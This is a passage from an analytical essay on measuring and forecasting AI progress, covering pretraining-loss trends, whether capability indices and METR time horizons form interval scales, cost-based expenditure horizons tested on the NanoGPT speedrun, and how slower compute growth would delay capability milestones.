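Progress since GPT-4 could therefore represent anything from a modest to an enormous increase in effective compute, and the next step could be easy or out of reach. The exponent for code may also differ from the one for text, which adds to the uncertainty.

### A sudden bend in the curve

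METR fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's 13 published models, with the slope changing in February 2026 (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Loss fell by 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the recent rate, loss would take five or six months to fall from 0.76 to the next range Pachocki names, compared with about three years at the earlier rate.

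A single power law with steadily growing compute cannot produce this bend, because its curve only flattens over time. At the growth rates used earlier, a frontier developer's reducible loss falls by 31% a year. A fall of 0.022 would mean that only about 0.07 of reducible loss remained and that the floor was near 0.83. OpenAI's newer models are already well below that floor. A forecaster who fitted the loss formula to the data up to 2025 could easily have concluded that pretraining had nearly reached its limit.

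The simplest explanation for the recent slope is that effective compute for pretraining did not grow steadily. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then released a model in about March 2026 that combined two years of research. Several larger training runs followed in quick succession. If so, the recent slope reflects catching up and will not last. Pachocki similarly credits mostly long-term research and investment in compute. He gives automation a smaller role, though he says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. The average fall in loss from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76, about 0.04 a year, may be a safer guide than either of METR's two slopes.

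Part of the bend may also come from how OpenAI measured the loss. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible because the sample of held-out code is small. He also passes on a concern that the graph may not correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

A tokenizer that splits the same code into fewer, longer tokens raises the loss per token, because each token contains more to predict. If GPT-4o's new tokenizer produces 10% fewer tokens, its loss of 0.904 would correspond to 0.81 on the old scale. That would be a large improvement on GPT-4's 0.91, but the graph would show almost none. Loss would then have fallen faster before 2026 than METR's first line implies, and the bend would be less sharp. But the tokenizer changed in 2024, so this can't explain the steep fall two years later.

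Microsoft tested its own model, MAI-2 Base, on the same code and reported a loss of 0.819, close to the loss of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two losses are directly comparable because both companies use the same tokenizer. Microsoft suggests that other developers use a test set available to everyone and report the loss per byte of text, which doesn't depend on how a tokenizer divides the text.

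### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan responded in December 2026 by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and comparing loss with Anthropic's version of the capability index. ITHome gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points lower than o3. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scoring 130, 133 and 140 despite almost identical losses.

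Pachocki thinks pretraining creates abilities that reinforcement learning and other methods bring out later, and he lists as a weakness of loss that it doesn't reflect these later gains. Loss may therefore indicate how much later training can achieve with a given base model. It can't predict when a developer will achieve it, and index scores at the same loss differed by 22 points within a year.

The two metrics also show progress accelerating at different times. Epoch AI's index sped up in 2024, when OpenAI's loss was almost flat. In 2026 the loss began to fall seven times as fast, while the index rose from 155 points for GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 eleven months later, or about 21 points a year, one and a half times the earlier trend. Some of the gains from better pretraining may still be to come, since developers need time to build on a new base model. A given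 fall in loss may also add fewer index points than the correlation across earlier generations of models suggests.

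## Whether the units of a metric measure amounts of ability

A rise of 21 index points a year is one and a half times as fast as a rise of 14 only if a point represents the same amount of ability at 170 as at 140. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026), the essay that compared the two opening charts, argues that no existing measure of AI capability meets this condition.

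A scale with equal units is an interval scale. On the Celsius scale, the increase from 10 to 20 degrees is the same as the increase from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10 because the zero is arbitrary. Anyone who says that progress is accelerating, or that returns to compute are diminishing, is comparing the sizes of two increases, so they need an interval scale. To say that one model is twice as capable as another, they also need a true zero.

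A benchmark score accurately counts correct answers, but it is harder to infer from those answers the skill they test, and from that skill what people care about. If one pupil gets six sums out of ten right and another gets four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but we wouldn't call them 50% better. A loose correlation between score and skill is enough to make the ranking probably right, but for equal differences in score to mean equal differences in skill, the relationship between the two would have to be close to a physical law.

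Even the ranking of two models may be uncertain. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* describes two models on FrontierMath. One solves about 40% of the ordinary problems and 20% of the hardest, while the other solves 60% and 5%. Which model is better at mathematics depends on how much weight the hardest problems get. A sudden gain of 20 percentage points could also mean that a model had learned one trick that solves 60 similar problems in a set of 300.

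### How the link function sets the index's intervals

In the ECI's formula for a model's score, σ(a(θ − d)), the S-shaped σ is the *link function*, which relates scores to differences in capability θ. If the slope a is 1, a rise from 50% to 88% takes two units of capability, and so does a rise from 88% to 98.2%. If the link were a straight line, the first rise would take nearly four times as much capability as the second.

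These options fit the benchmark data about equally well. Ho and colleagues compared the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0 and 100%, and each explained 86–87% of the variation in scores. Lewis considers the choice a fairly minor problem for the overall picture, because the index correlates at about 0.97 with the models' rank order. But rank would be a poor measure of progress, because a company could climb 100 places by releasing one large advance as 100 small upgrades.

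A more serious problem is that very different scales can predict identical scores. Suppose a researcher replaces θ with φ = 2^(θ/5), which doubles every five index points. Substituting θ = 5·log₂ φ into the formula gives

score = σ(a(5·log₂ φ − d))

Every model's predicted score on every benchmark is the same whether ability is measured by θ or φ. But at the recent trend, θ rises by 14 points each year, while φ grows sevenfold each year. The only reason to prefer θ is the assumption that all benchmarks have the same curve, apart from being shifted or stretched. Lewis doubts that this is true of real benchmarks. Without that assumption, the scores determine only the order of the models.

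The slope a, called *discrimination*, differs between benchmarks, so one more unit of capability doesn't always multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same factor. A gain of 13 index points multiplies the odds by 16 on ARC-AGI and by about 2.8 on WeirdML. If all benchmarks had the same slope, the factor would be the same on every question, and the index would be an interval scale of odds, like Elo. Even then, the unit would describe success at answering benchmark questions, which may not be proportional to ability at anything else.

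### From a straight line in score to an exponential in minutes

METR measures the difficulty of its tasks directly, in minutes of human work, so the time horizon depends less on the link function and is in minutes whichever curve is used. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) replaced the logistic curve with several alternatives, including a simple moving average. For Claude Opus 4.6, the model most sensitive to this choice, 50% horizons from reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5, and 80% horizons by a factor of two.

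Lewis questions whether minutes measure ability. He found that the logarithm of the horizon rises almost linearly with the share of METR's tasks that a model solves, and each doubling of the horizon corresponds to an increase of about six percentage points in that share. *How to game the METR plot* had already suggested that the horizon may add little information to plain accuracy.

The figure of six points follows from how METR's tasks are spread. The roughly 230 tasks run from one second to just under 30 hours, a range of 16.7 doublings. If they were spread evenly over those doublings, and a model mostly solved the tasks shorter than its horizon, each doubling would add 100/16.7 = 6 points. The horizon is then

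h = h₀·2^(S/6)

where S is the score in percentage points and h₀ is a constant. A straight line in score therefore becomes an exponential in minutes.

This relationship alone doesn't make the exponential an artefact. If METR had spaced its tasks evenly by length in hours, a model with a three-hour horizon would score about 10% and one with a 12-hour horizon about 40%. The raw score would rise exponentially too, while the estimated horizons would be roughly the same as they are now. Lewis needs a separate reason to prefer the logarithm, and the one he gives is based on how people work.

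The times people take to complete a task are roughly log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Psychologists who study test-taking often use a model of the form

log(time) = difficulty − ability

Under this model, a more able person takes the same fraction of a less able person's time on every task. If a colleague takes 30 minutes on one task and 30 hours on another, someone three times as fast takes 10 minutes and 10 hours. METR's data fit this pattern reasonably well, with about 80% of individual attempts within a factor of three of a task's estimated true length. On tasks taken from METR's own code, its engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it hired to do them.

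Much of the difference came from knowing the code, so few people would conclude that those engineers had ten times as much ability. If ability corresponds to the logarithm of time, as in the formula, then the horizon's exponential growth means that ability is growing steadily. The formula also implies that a task's length depends on who is timed doing it. A two-hour task becomes a four-hour task if METR hires slower people, although this would shift the whole trend without changing its doubling time.

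Lewis accepts that one can instead read the data with minutes as the true unit. Human ability would then also span many orders of magnitude, from a child learning multiplication to a doctoral student in mathematics, and a model 100 times as capable as an average expert might still be far below the best humans. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* goes further and casts doubt on whether time is a common unit of difficulty for very different kinds of work.

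### One update larger than all earlier progress

The choice of scale matters most for recent models. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, has a horizon of 719 minutes. If ability is proportional to minutes, this update added 1.45 times as much ability as all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis finds this absurd for a routine update. On a logarithmic scale, the update is 1.3 doublings, compared with 13 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5.

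These figures are uncertain. METR's (2026) first estimate of Opus 4.5's horizon had a 95% interval from one hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. Opus 4.6 also did unusually well on a few public tasks. Without those tasks, its horizon would be 431 minutes, and the update would be only about half as large as all earlier progress. Lewis notes that, measured by the 80% horizon, the update is about 40% as large as all earlier progress.

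Better data wouldn't remove the problem, however, because on any exponential the latest doubling adds as much as everything before it. Multiplying all horizons by a constant, to allow for messier tasks or a stricter success rate, doesn't remove it either, since both sides of the comparison change by the same factor. Lewis also compares the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The second was about 30 times as large in minutes and possibly twice as large on an early version of Epoch AI's index, yet many people found it less impressive.

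The conclusion is absurd only if minutes are supposed to measure ability in general. A manager who wants to hand over a single uninterrupted job may reasonably say that going from five hours to 12 added more than all earlier progress. Similarly, when a company's annual revenue more than doubles, the increase is larger than the previous year's total.

### Did the tests cause the acceleration of 2024?

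Both the index and the time horizon began to rise faster in 2024. Ho and colleagues present their statistical model as a way to detect such accelerations, but Lewis suggests that a change in the tests could have made both rise faster.

On the index, benchmarks released since the start of 2024 distinguish between models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, or about twice as sharply if the fit omits Epoch AI's penalty on large slopes. Many of the newer benchmarks test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Because the fit estimates a slope for each benchmark, sharper benchmarks alone should not bend the trend. They could still bend it if their curves have different shapes, or if they shift the index towards skills at which reasoning models are unusually good.

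METR's task set is similarly divided. The shortest quarter of its tasks are single steps of software work, called SWAA, and most of the rest are longer tasks from a set called HCAST. Raw scores start rising faster at about 25%, which is where models have solved all the SWAA tasks. Lewis expects scores to differ more between models on longer tasks, because a model has to get many steps right in a row. If a model's success rate per step rises from 90% to 95%, its score rises by five points on one-step tasks but by 25 points on ten-step tasks, from 35% to 60%.

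Lewis thinks fitting one curve to two kinds of task also explains an odd result from METR. When METR edited the data so that Opus 4.6 solved every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Better results on short tasks make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% success at a shorter task length. METR's simpler explanation is that the logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so a few careless failures flatten it.

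WeirdML, a single benchmark with low discrimination, gives Lewis some support because progress on it did not accelerate. But METR found that removing the SWAA tasks changes time horizons by less than 10%. If horizons have been doubling every seven months and growth becomes 40% faster, the horizon a year later is 1.6 times what it would have been, so an error of 10% is too small to produce the bend. The seam is therefore a weak explanation for the bend in the time horizon, though this test doesn't apply to the index.

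Epoch AI also checked whether the timing of releases could have produced the acceleration. It prepared the data in four ways, one of which fills in values between releases so that more frequent releases don't look like faster progress. The acceleration appeared in all four, so release timing doesn't explain it, but a change in the benchmarks still could.

The main rival explanation is a real change in the models. Tillman (2026), in *Two kinds of test-time scaling*, attributes the speed-up chiefly to long chains of reasoning trained by reinforcement learning. Both explanations may be partly right, and they are hard to separate because researchers wrote reasoning benchmarks around the time companies released reasoning models. Lewis calls his own case far from conclusive. Old benchmarks may look less sharp only because most of the models in the data are too strong for them.

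### Units that people value

One reply to Lewis is to choose a metric whose units already mean something. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* makes many of the same criticisms of benchmark scores, but it is less critical of time horizons, agents' profits and studies of how much faster people work with AI. It also accepts Elo ratings as clear measurements of something narrower.

In games, the odds of winning are a ratio scale, and winning is nearly the same as being good at the game. Outside games, the odds also depend on how precisely the contest distinguishes the contestants. Lewis imagines a worker, Alice, who is 10% more productive than Bob. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will nearly always hire Alice, while one who notices only differences of 50% will often hire Bob. Alice's odds of getting the job are much higher with the first employer, even though her productivity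 is the same. Similarly, a model that beats another in 99.9% of coding contests isn't necessarily a thousand times better at coding.

Lewis considers money the least bad unit, because it measures what people will pay for a model without requiring a definition of ability. Money is only loosely related to the other metrics. As time horizons rose from about one hour to five, METR's estimates of AI's effect on software engineers' productivity, which come with many caveats, went from a 20% loss to a 20% gain. A trend measured in a meaningful unit can still be unsafe to extend. One reader of the essay pointed out that Anthropic's revenue, if its growth continued, would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years.

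Fogelson and colleagues reach a similar position from the theory of meek and mighty metrics. Researchers usually choose a metric because it ranks models correctly, but the size of a gap between models on that metric may not mean anything. For example, the gap between the United States and China could grow on one metric and shrink on a closely related one. Fogelson and colleagues therefore ask analysts to choose a metric by its utility, meaning how much a given improvement matters for some real purpose.

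How much an improvement in success rate is worth depends heavily on what the model is used for. Suppose each success earns a firm $10 and each failure costs it $100. The firm gains from using the model only if the success rate is above 91%, so an improvement from 50% to 90% is worth nothing to it, while an improvement from 90% to 99% is worth $8.90 per task. Now suppose another firm earns $100 per success and can discard failures for free. The first improvement is worth $40 per task to that firm and the second only $9. Returns therefore rise from the first improvement to the second for one firm and fall for the other, and both firms value the improvements correctly.

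### What the order of models can establish

If a metric only ranks models, any rescaling that preserves the ranking is equally valid, so a claim about progress is sound only if it holds under every such rescaling.

| Claim | Sound on order alone? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One model is more capable than another | yes | uses only the ranking |
| A developer reached a given level 14 months after its rival | yes | compares two dates at one level |
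| A new method matches an old result with half the compute | yes | compares two amounts of compute at one level |
| One developer went from GPT-4's level to o1's faster than another | yes | both covered the same range |
| The best models have stopped improving | yes | no rescaling turns a standstill into a rise |
| Progress is accelerating | no | compares increases in different ranges |
| Returns to compute are diminishing | no | compares increases in different ranges |
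| The gap in performance is closing | no | depends on the size of a unit |

The last row covers the distinction between meek and mighty metrics, because accuracy and nines of reliability rank models identically but fall into different classes. The delay in months between two developers doesn't depend on the scale, and neither does effective compute, which compares the operations needed for equal performance. Both can support quantitative forecasts even if Lewis is right, but neither shows how much a delay or a tenfold increase in compute matters.

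Lewis thinks we sometimes know more than order, because people can often rank large differences as well as levels. For example, most would agree that the United States and North Korea differ more in how democratic they are than Iceland and the United States do, even though they have no unit of democracy. Similarly, capability is closer to a linear function of the index than to a linear function of the index raised to the 250th power. But this kind of judgment is too vague to show whether progress this year was 1.5 times as fast as last year.

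Agreeing on a scale wouldn't settle the shape of the trend either. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* assumes that difficulty rises with the logarithm of human time and fits four curves to models' ability over time. A straight line, two accelerating curves and one that levels off fit about equally well. The straight line reaches a one-month horizon in September 2028 on average, and the faster of the two accelerating curves reaches it in November 2027. The curve that levels off almost never reaches it.

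### Score as a function of spending

Cost-based metrics avoid part of the problem by measuring in dollars. METR's *Metrics of Agent Ability* (July 2026) starts from two curves: s_A(x), the score an AI agent reaches after spending x dollars, and s_H(x), the score a human reaches for the same money. A metric reduces these curves to one number, and the best metric depends on the shape of the curves.

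| Metric | Suits | Breaks down when |
|---|---|---|
| Score at fixed spending | curves that level off early | the score is still rising at that budget |
| Spending at fixed score | new models that do the same work for a constant fraction of the cost | a model never reaches the score |
| Returns to spending | log-linear curves and power laws | the curve has neither shape |
| Score adjusted for cost | buyers who can put a price on a better score | nobody agrees on the price |
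| Expenditure horizon | agents that win at low budgets and lose at high ones | agents win at every budget, or the two curves are almost parallel |
| Human cost divided by agent cost, at fixed score | curves that differ by a constant factor in cost | the ratio changes with the chosen score |

Most benchmark results are scores at a fixed level of spending. That works for HealthBench, where scores level off at small budgets, but not for FrontierMath, where most newer models keep improving as spending rises. Measuring the spending needed to reach a fixed score is useful for tracking falling prices, but it misses much of the progress of newer models, which often reach scores that older ones could not reach at any price.

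Returns to spending are measured in points per doubling on a log-linear curve, and on a power law as an elasticity, the percentage by which the score rises when spending rises by 1%. Both depend on the units of the score, so Lewis's objection applies fully to them. For example, a model whose accuracy rises by five points with every doubling of spending doesn't gain the same number of nines each time.

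Spending at fixed score and the expenditure horizon need only the order of scores. The expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as a human with the same money:

x* = the largest x for which s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)

Any rescaling of the score that preserves its order changes both curves in the same way, so they still cross at the same number of dollars. The result therefore has a real unit, though it measures an agent's value on one task rather than its general ability.

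Suppose a human speeds up a program by 1% for every $2,500, and an agent speeds it up by 0.02·√x percent for x dollars. At $2,500 both achieve 1%, so the expenditure horizon is $2,500. However, the agent saves the most money if it is stopped at $625. By then it has produced a gain of 0.5%, which would have cost $1,250 in human labour, so it has saved $625. METR considers this saving closer to an agent's economic value than the horizon is, but finds the horizon easier to explain and estimate.

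The example also shows how sensitive the horizon can be. If the human cost of a 1% gain is H and the agent's gain is c·x^γ, the curves cross at

x* = (c·H)^(1/(1−γ))

With γ = 0.5, as in the example, a fourfold error in H causes a sixteenfold error in the horizon. As γ approaches 1, the curves become more nearly parallel and the error grows.

### The expenditure horizon on NanoGPT

METR tried the metric on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight AI chips. Contributors have set 82 records since May 2024, cutting the time from about 45 minutes to under two.

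To estimate the human curve, METR interviewed two prolific contributors, who reported about 140 hours of work on six records that together cut training time by 9.8%. METR settled on about 16 hours for each 1% reduction, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The cost per 1% stayed surprisingly stable as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. METR calls the estimate highly uncertain, and the estimate leaves out much background reading and discussion.

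Six models then worked alone from the 78th record, a time of about 86 seconds, with up to $10,000 each for tokens and experiments. Their apparent progress was partly luck, because training times vary from run to run and an agent that tries many versions will find some that happen to be fast. When METR retimed the solutions, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 showed no gain and had horizons of $0, while the other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and reached $2,300, and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% and reached $3,300. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only the changes that made up about 50% of GPT-5.5's gain and about 60% of Claude Opus 4.8's.

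The newer models' gains grew roughly with the logarithm of spending, so their curve must eventually fall below the human line, which is straight. Agents can therefore be cheaper than humans at first and more expensive later. METR's explanation is that running an agent twice doesn't help much if both runs find the same kinds of improvement. METR values all the human work on the contest at about $250,000.

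The assumed cost of human work matters a great deal, as the formula predicts:

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

When that cost changes tenfold, the horizon of Opus 4.8 changes by a factor of 120. The two models swap places in the first row, although METR describes the ranking as roughly stable. Growth rates can't be calculated from a horizon of $0, so these results don't yet give a doubling time like the one for time horizons.

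The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the study left out Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, all released before or soon after the study appeared. The study also left out teams of people and AI, which could do better than either alone. If agents come to outperform humans at every budget, the curves will no longer cross and the expenditure horizon will have no finite value. The ratio of human to agent cost at a fixed score and the agents' own returns to spending would still be usable metrics.

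## Forecasts of progress if compute growth changes

To forecast a metric from compute, a forecaster needs to project training compute and improvements in algorithms and data, then use a curve that relates effective compute to the metric. Many forecasts don't project these separately. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six methods. Some predict a benchmark score directly from compute or release date, while others first predict an intermediate measure, such as an Elo rating. A forecast based on release dates assumes that compute will keep growing and algorithms will keep improving as before, so it can't show what happens if one of them slows down.

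### Halving the growth of compute

At the growth rates used earlier, training compute grows by a factor of 4.1 a year, and algorithms and data improve by a factor of 2.8. If compute growth halved, compute would double every 12 months instead of every six. The effect on algorithms is less clear, so the table includes one case in which they keep improving at the same rate and one in which that rate halves too.

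The benchmark score follows the sigmoid from the first section, starting at 27%. The index rises 14 points a year at current growth, and the time horizon starts at one hour and doubles every 130.8 days.

| After five years | Growth continues | Only compute growth halves | Both halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute | 190,000-fold | 5,800-fold | 440-fold |
| Benchmark accuracy | 99.99% | 99.85% | 98.6% |
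| Gain on the index | 70 points | 50 points | 35 points |
| Time horizon | 16,000 hours | 980 hours | 126 hours |

The benchmark forecast changes little, because all three paths end near the ceiling. After one year, however, the accuracies would be 75%, 62% and 51%. The slowdown lowers the forecast index score by 20 or 35 points and shortens the forecast time horizon from about eight years of full-time work to six months or three weeks.

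A slowdown delays every metric by the same amount, because it only postpones the date at which effective compute reaches a given level. Progress that would have taken five years takes seven if only compute growth slows, and ten if algorithmic progress slows too. The same five-year delay can therefore be reported as a loss of 1.4 points of accuracy or as a 99% shorter time horizon.

A one-off cut in compute delays progress much less than slower growth does. If a developer loses half its compute and then resumes its old growth rate, it falls about three and a half months, or four index points, behind where it would have been, assuming its algorithms are unaffected. The delay doesn't grow after that. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues similarly that each step up in capability takes multiplicatively more compute, so giving up a large share of compute sets a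 developer back less than one might expect.

### A model in which algorithms depend on compute

Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, and experiments take compute. Whitfill and colleagues built this dependence into a model of METR's time horizon. They write the horizon as Y = F(A·C), where C is training compute, A is the multiplier from better algorithms, and F is any differentiable function. For the growth of A they borrow an equation from the economics of innovation:

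dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

E is the compute spent on experiments. The exponent λ describes how much additional experiments help, and β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. Both are positive.

Dividing by A shows that algorithms grow at a rate proportional to E^λ/A^β. This rate falls when A^β grows faster than E^λ and rises when it grows more slowly, so it settles where the two grow equally fast. Algorithms then grow λ/β times as fast as experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that the gap to this steady state halves within months, so they ignore the transition.

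They also assume that training and experiments each take a constant share of total research compute. If g is the growth rate of that total (the yearly change in its logarithm), then

growth rate of the horizon = γ·(1 + λ/β)·g

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates. Under the model, γ must then have been constant too, which makes F a power law. If F remains a power law, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon, as in the last column of the table.

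Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and take a λ/β of 0.95 from earlier work on OpenAI. The horizon's growth rate is then 0.89 times that of compute. With compute growing 4.1-fold a year, the horizon would double every 6.7 months, close to the seven months that METR first measured.

### The experimental support

If F is a power law, models that share an algorithm but differ in compute should lie on a straight line on a log-log plot of horizon against compute, and the slope should be the same for every algorithm. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families. They estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores. They also ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, but less carefully than METR usually does.

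A single slope for all 30 data points explained 91% of the variation within the groups. The largest models fell below the line, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which left the larger models with too little data for their size. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss. This raised the share of variation explained to 95%, though the trend still flattened somewhat. They call the evidence consistent with the theory but not decisive.

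The test checks only the curve relating effective compute to the horizon. Neither the test nor the historical trends show whether algorithmic progress slows when compute growth does. The trends from 2019 to 2025 would look the same if algorithms had improved at a steady rate for reasons unrelated to compute. In that case, halving compute growth would cut the horizon's growth by only about a quarter.

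The same framework gives a rate of algorithmic progress, because any growth in the horizon that compute doesn't explain must come from algorithms. The estimate is 3.5-fold a year, but the 95% interval runs from about 1.9-fold to 37-fold.

### A seven-year delay

Whitfill and colleagues estimated future compute from OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, as reported by the news site The Information. They assumed that operations per dollar would keep improving at the 2018–2025 rate, and that growth after 2030 would stay at its 2029–2030 rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and then slows.

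A one-month horizon at 50% success then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, it arrives seven years later than the simple trend suggests. The stricter milestone slips further because more of the progress towards it falls after the slowdown. If growth drops to a fraction f of its old rate in year T, a milestone that the old trend put in a later year t is delayed by

(t − T)·(1/f − 1)

With f = 1/3 and T = 2028, a milestone due in 2029 arrives two years late, and one due in 2031 arrives six years late.

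The delay at 80% therefore depends on how far the 80% horizon lags behind the 50% horizon, which varies between models. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 50% horizon was four times as long as the 80% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5, it was nearly eleven times as long: METR first measured 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. If horizons double every seven months, these ratios correspond to lags of 14 months and two years. If growth slowed to a third of that rate, both lags would triple.

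Whitfill and colleagues tried two changes to the model. When they let γ fall as compute grows, to match the flattening in their data, the projected arrival of a one-week horizon at 50% success was delayed by seven years instead of two. When they added human researchers as a second input to algorithmic progress, with staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cut the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

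The spending path may be the weakest part of the forecast, and the scenario is presented as primarily illustrative. The path covers only OpenAI, and revenue has since grown quickly across the industry. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at an annual rate of eightfold. If such growth continued, it could pay for more compute than OpenAI planned in 2025.

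### Faster progress without faster compute growth

The model predicts that time horizons can grow faster for long only if compute also grows faster. But METR's recent doubling time of 130.8 days would require compute to grow almost ninefold a year, while Fogelson and colleagues and Epoch AI estimate that training compute grows only four- to fivefold. The essay *METR Time Horizons* similarly estimates that two years of doubling every 3.5 months would make horizons about ten times as long as under the old trend, without faster growth in compute costs. It concludes that capabilities depend less on compute than people had believed.

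METR's study of Anthropic is a more direct test, because METR could see how much compute the company used. METR staff worked there for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, with access to internal benchmark scores, training compute data and about 15 interviews. They had reason to expect little acceleration. METR explains in its summary that returns diminish and progress relies on growing compute, so a marked speed-up would probably require a remarkable increase in other inputs.

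METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The estimate from the capability index is 1.9, but it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other choices of analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

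Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says in its opening note that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. But the result surprised informed forecasters. thezvi notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

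### Can the model be repaired?

METR's finding concerns training compute, while Whitfill and colleagues' model also includes the compute used for experiments. Anthropic could in principle have improved its algorithms faster by running far more experiments. But with training compute still growing 4.1-fold a year, experimental compute would have to grow about 55-fold a year to make progress 1.9 times as fast. A company might manage that briefly by moving chips from other uses, but it could hardly sustain it.

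Research labour is a more promising explanation. The version of the model with researchers includes only human staff, but AI systems now do part of the work. With the paper's values and the same growth in training and experimental compute, effective labour would have to grow about 33-fold a year, instead of 1.6-fold, to make progress 1.9 times as fast.

That is a very high rate, though what Anthropic's employees told METR gives it some support. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with a previous model. The figures come from informal polls and interviews, and METR finds them hard to interpret. People may also become much faster at individual tasks without the company's research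 speeding up as much.

If labour did grow that fast, halving the growth of compute would slow the horizon's growth by only about 23%. The effect of a compute slowdown would then depend mainly on whether AI research labour kept growing, and that labour itself runs on inference compute. Whitfill and colleagues say their model applies only until the start of any "software-only singularity", the extreme case in which AI research accelerates itself without more hardware.

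METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in the acceleration in late 2025. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR saw no sign that a shortage of training compute, experimental compute, data or new algorithms would stop progress within 12 months. But its view of these bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it isn't confident in its current view.

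### Raw compute on the horizontal axis

Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. He and his colleague Sam McCandlish both said that most of that year's Claude models used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Many used far fewer, according to ITHome.

Outside estimates of training compute can therefore be badly wrong. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Greenblatt's guess that Anthropic's Mythos took around 10²⁷ operations, which he based on the company's total supply of compute. That guess could be wrong because a company with enough chips for a training run of that size may use them for something else. Kaplan's "most" does allow for exceptions, however, and Mythos could be one.

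An error of this size can badly distort a curve fitted to raw compute. Suppose a model with 150 index points took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train and its successor, with 174 points, took 9 × 10²⁵. A forecaster who guesses 10²⁷ for the successor calculates a gain of about 16 points per tenfold increase in compute, when the true gain is about 50. The lower figure looks more reasonable only because the forecaster counted compute that the developer never used.

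Most of the improvement came from better algorithms, so the slope of 50 overstates the effect of compute. A forecast based on it would greatly exaggerate how much a slowdown in compute growth would slow progress. If a developer improved its models without increasing training compute, the line would be vertical and couldn't be used for forecasting.

Effective compute avoids this by counting better algorithms as additional operations, but a forecaster can't look it up in a company's records. Researchers infer it from model performance, so predicting it still requires a separate forecast of algorithmic progress, which is now the larger source of uncertainty. According to IT之家, McCandlish expects that progress may keep speeding up as AI does more of the algorithmic research, even if training runs hardly grow.

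Compute can still matter when training runs are small. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. In one version of their forecast, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training takes only a tenth of a developer's research compute and that experiments take most of the rest. Their model should therefore be plotted against total research compute, which a developer can increase tenfold without training a larger model. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who sees gains in compute efficiency as a very large component of the recent acceleration. Finding those gains may have taken a lot of compute.

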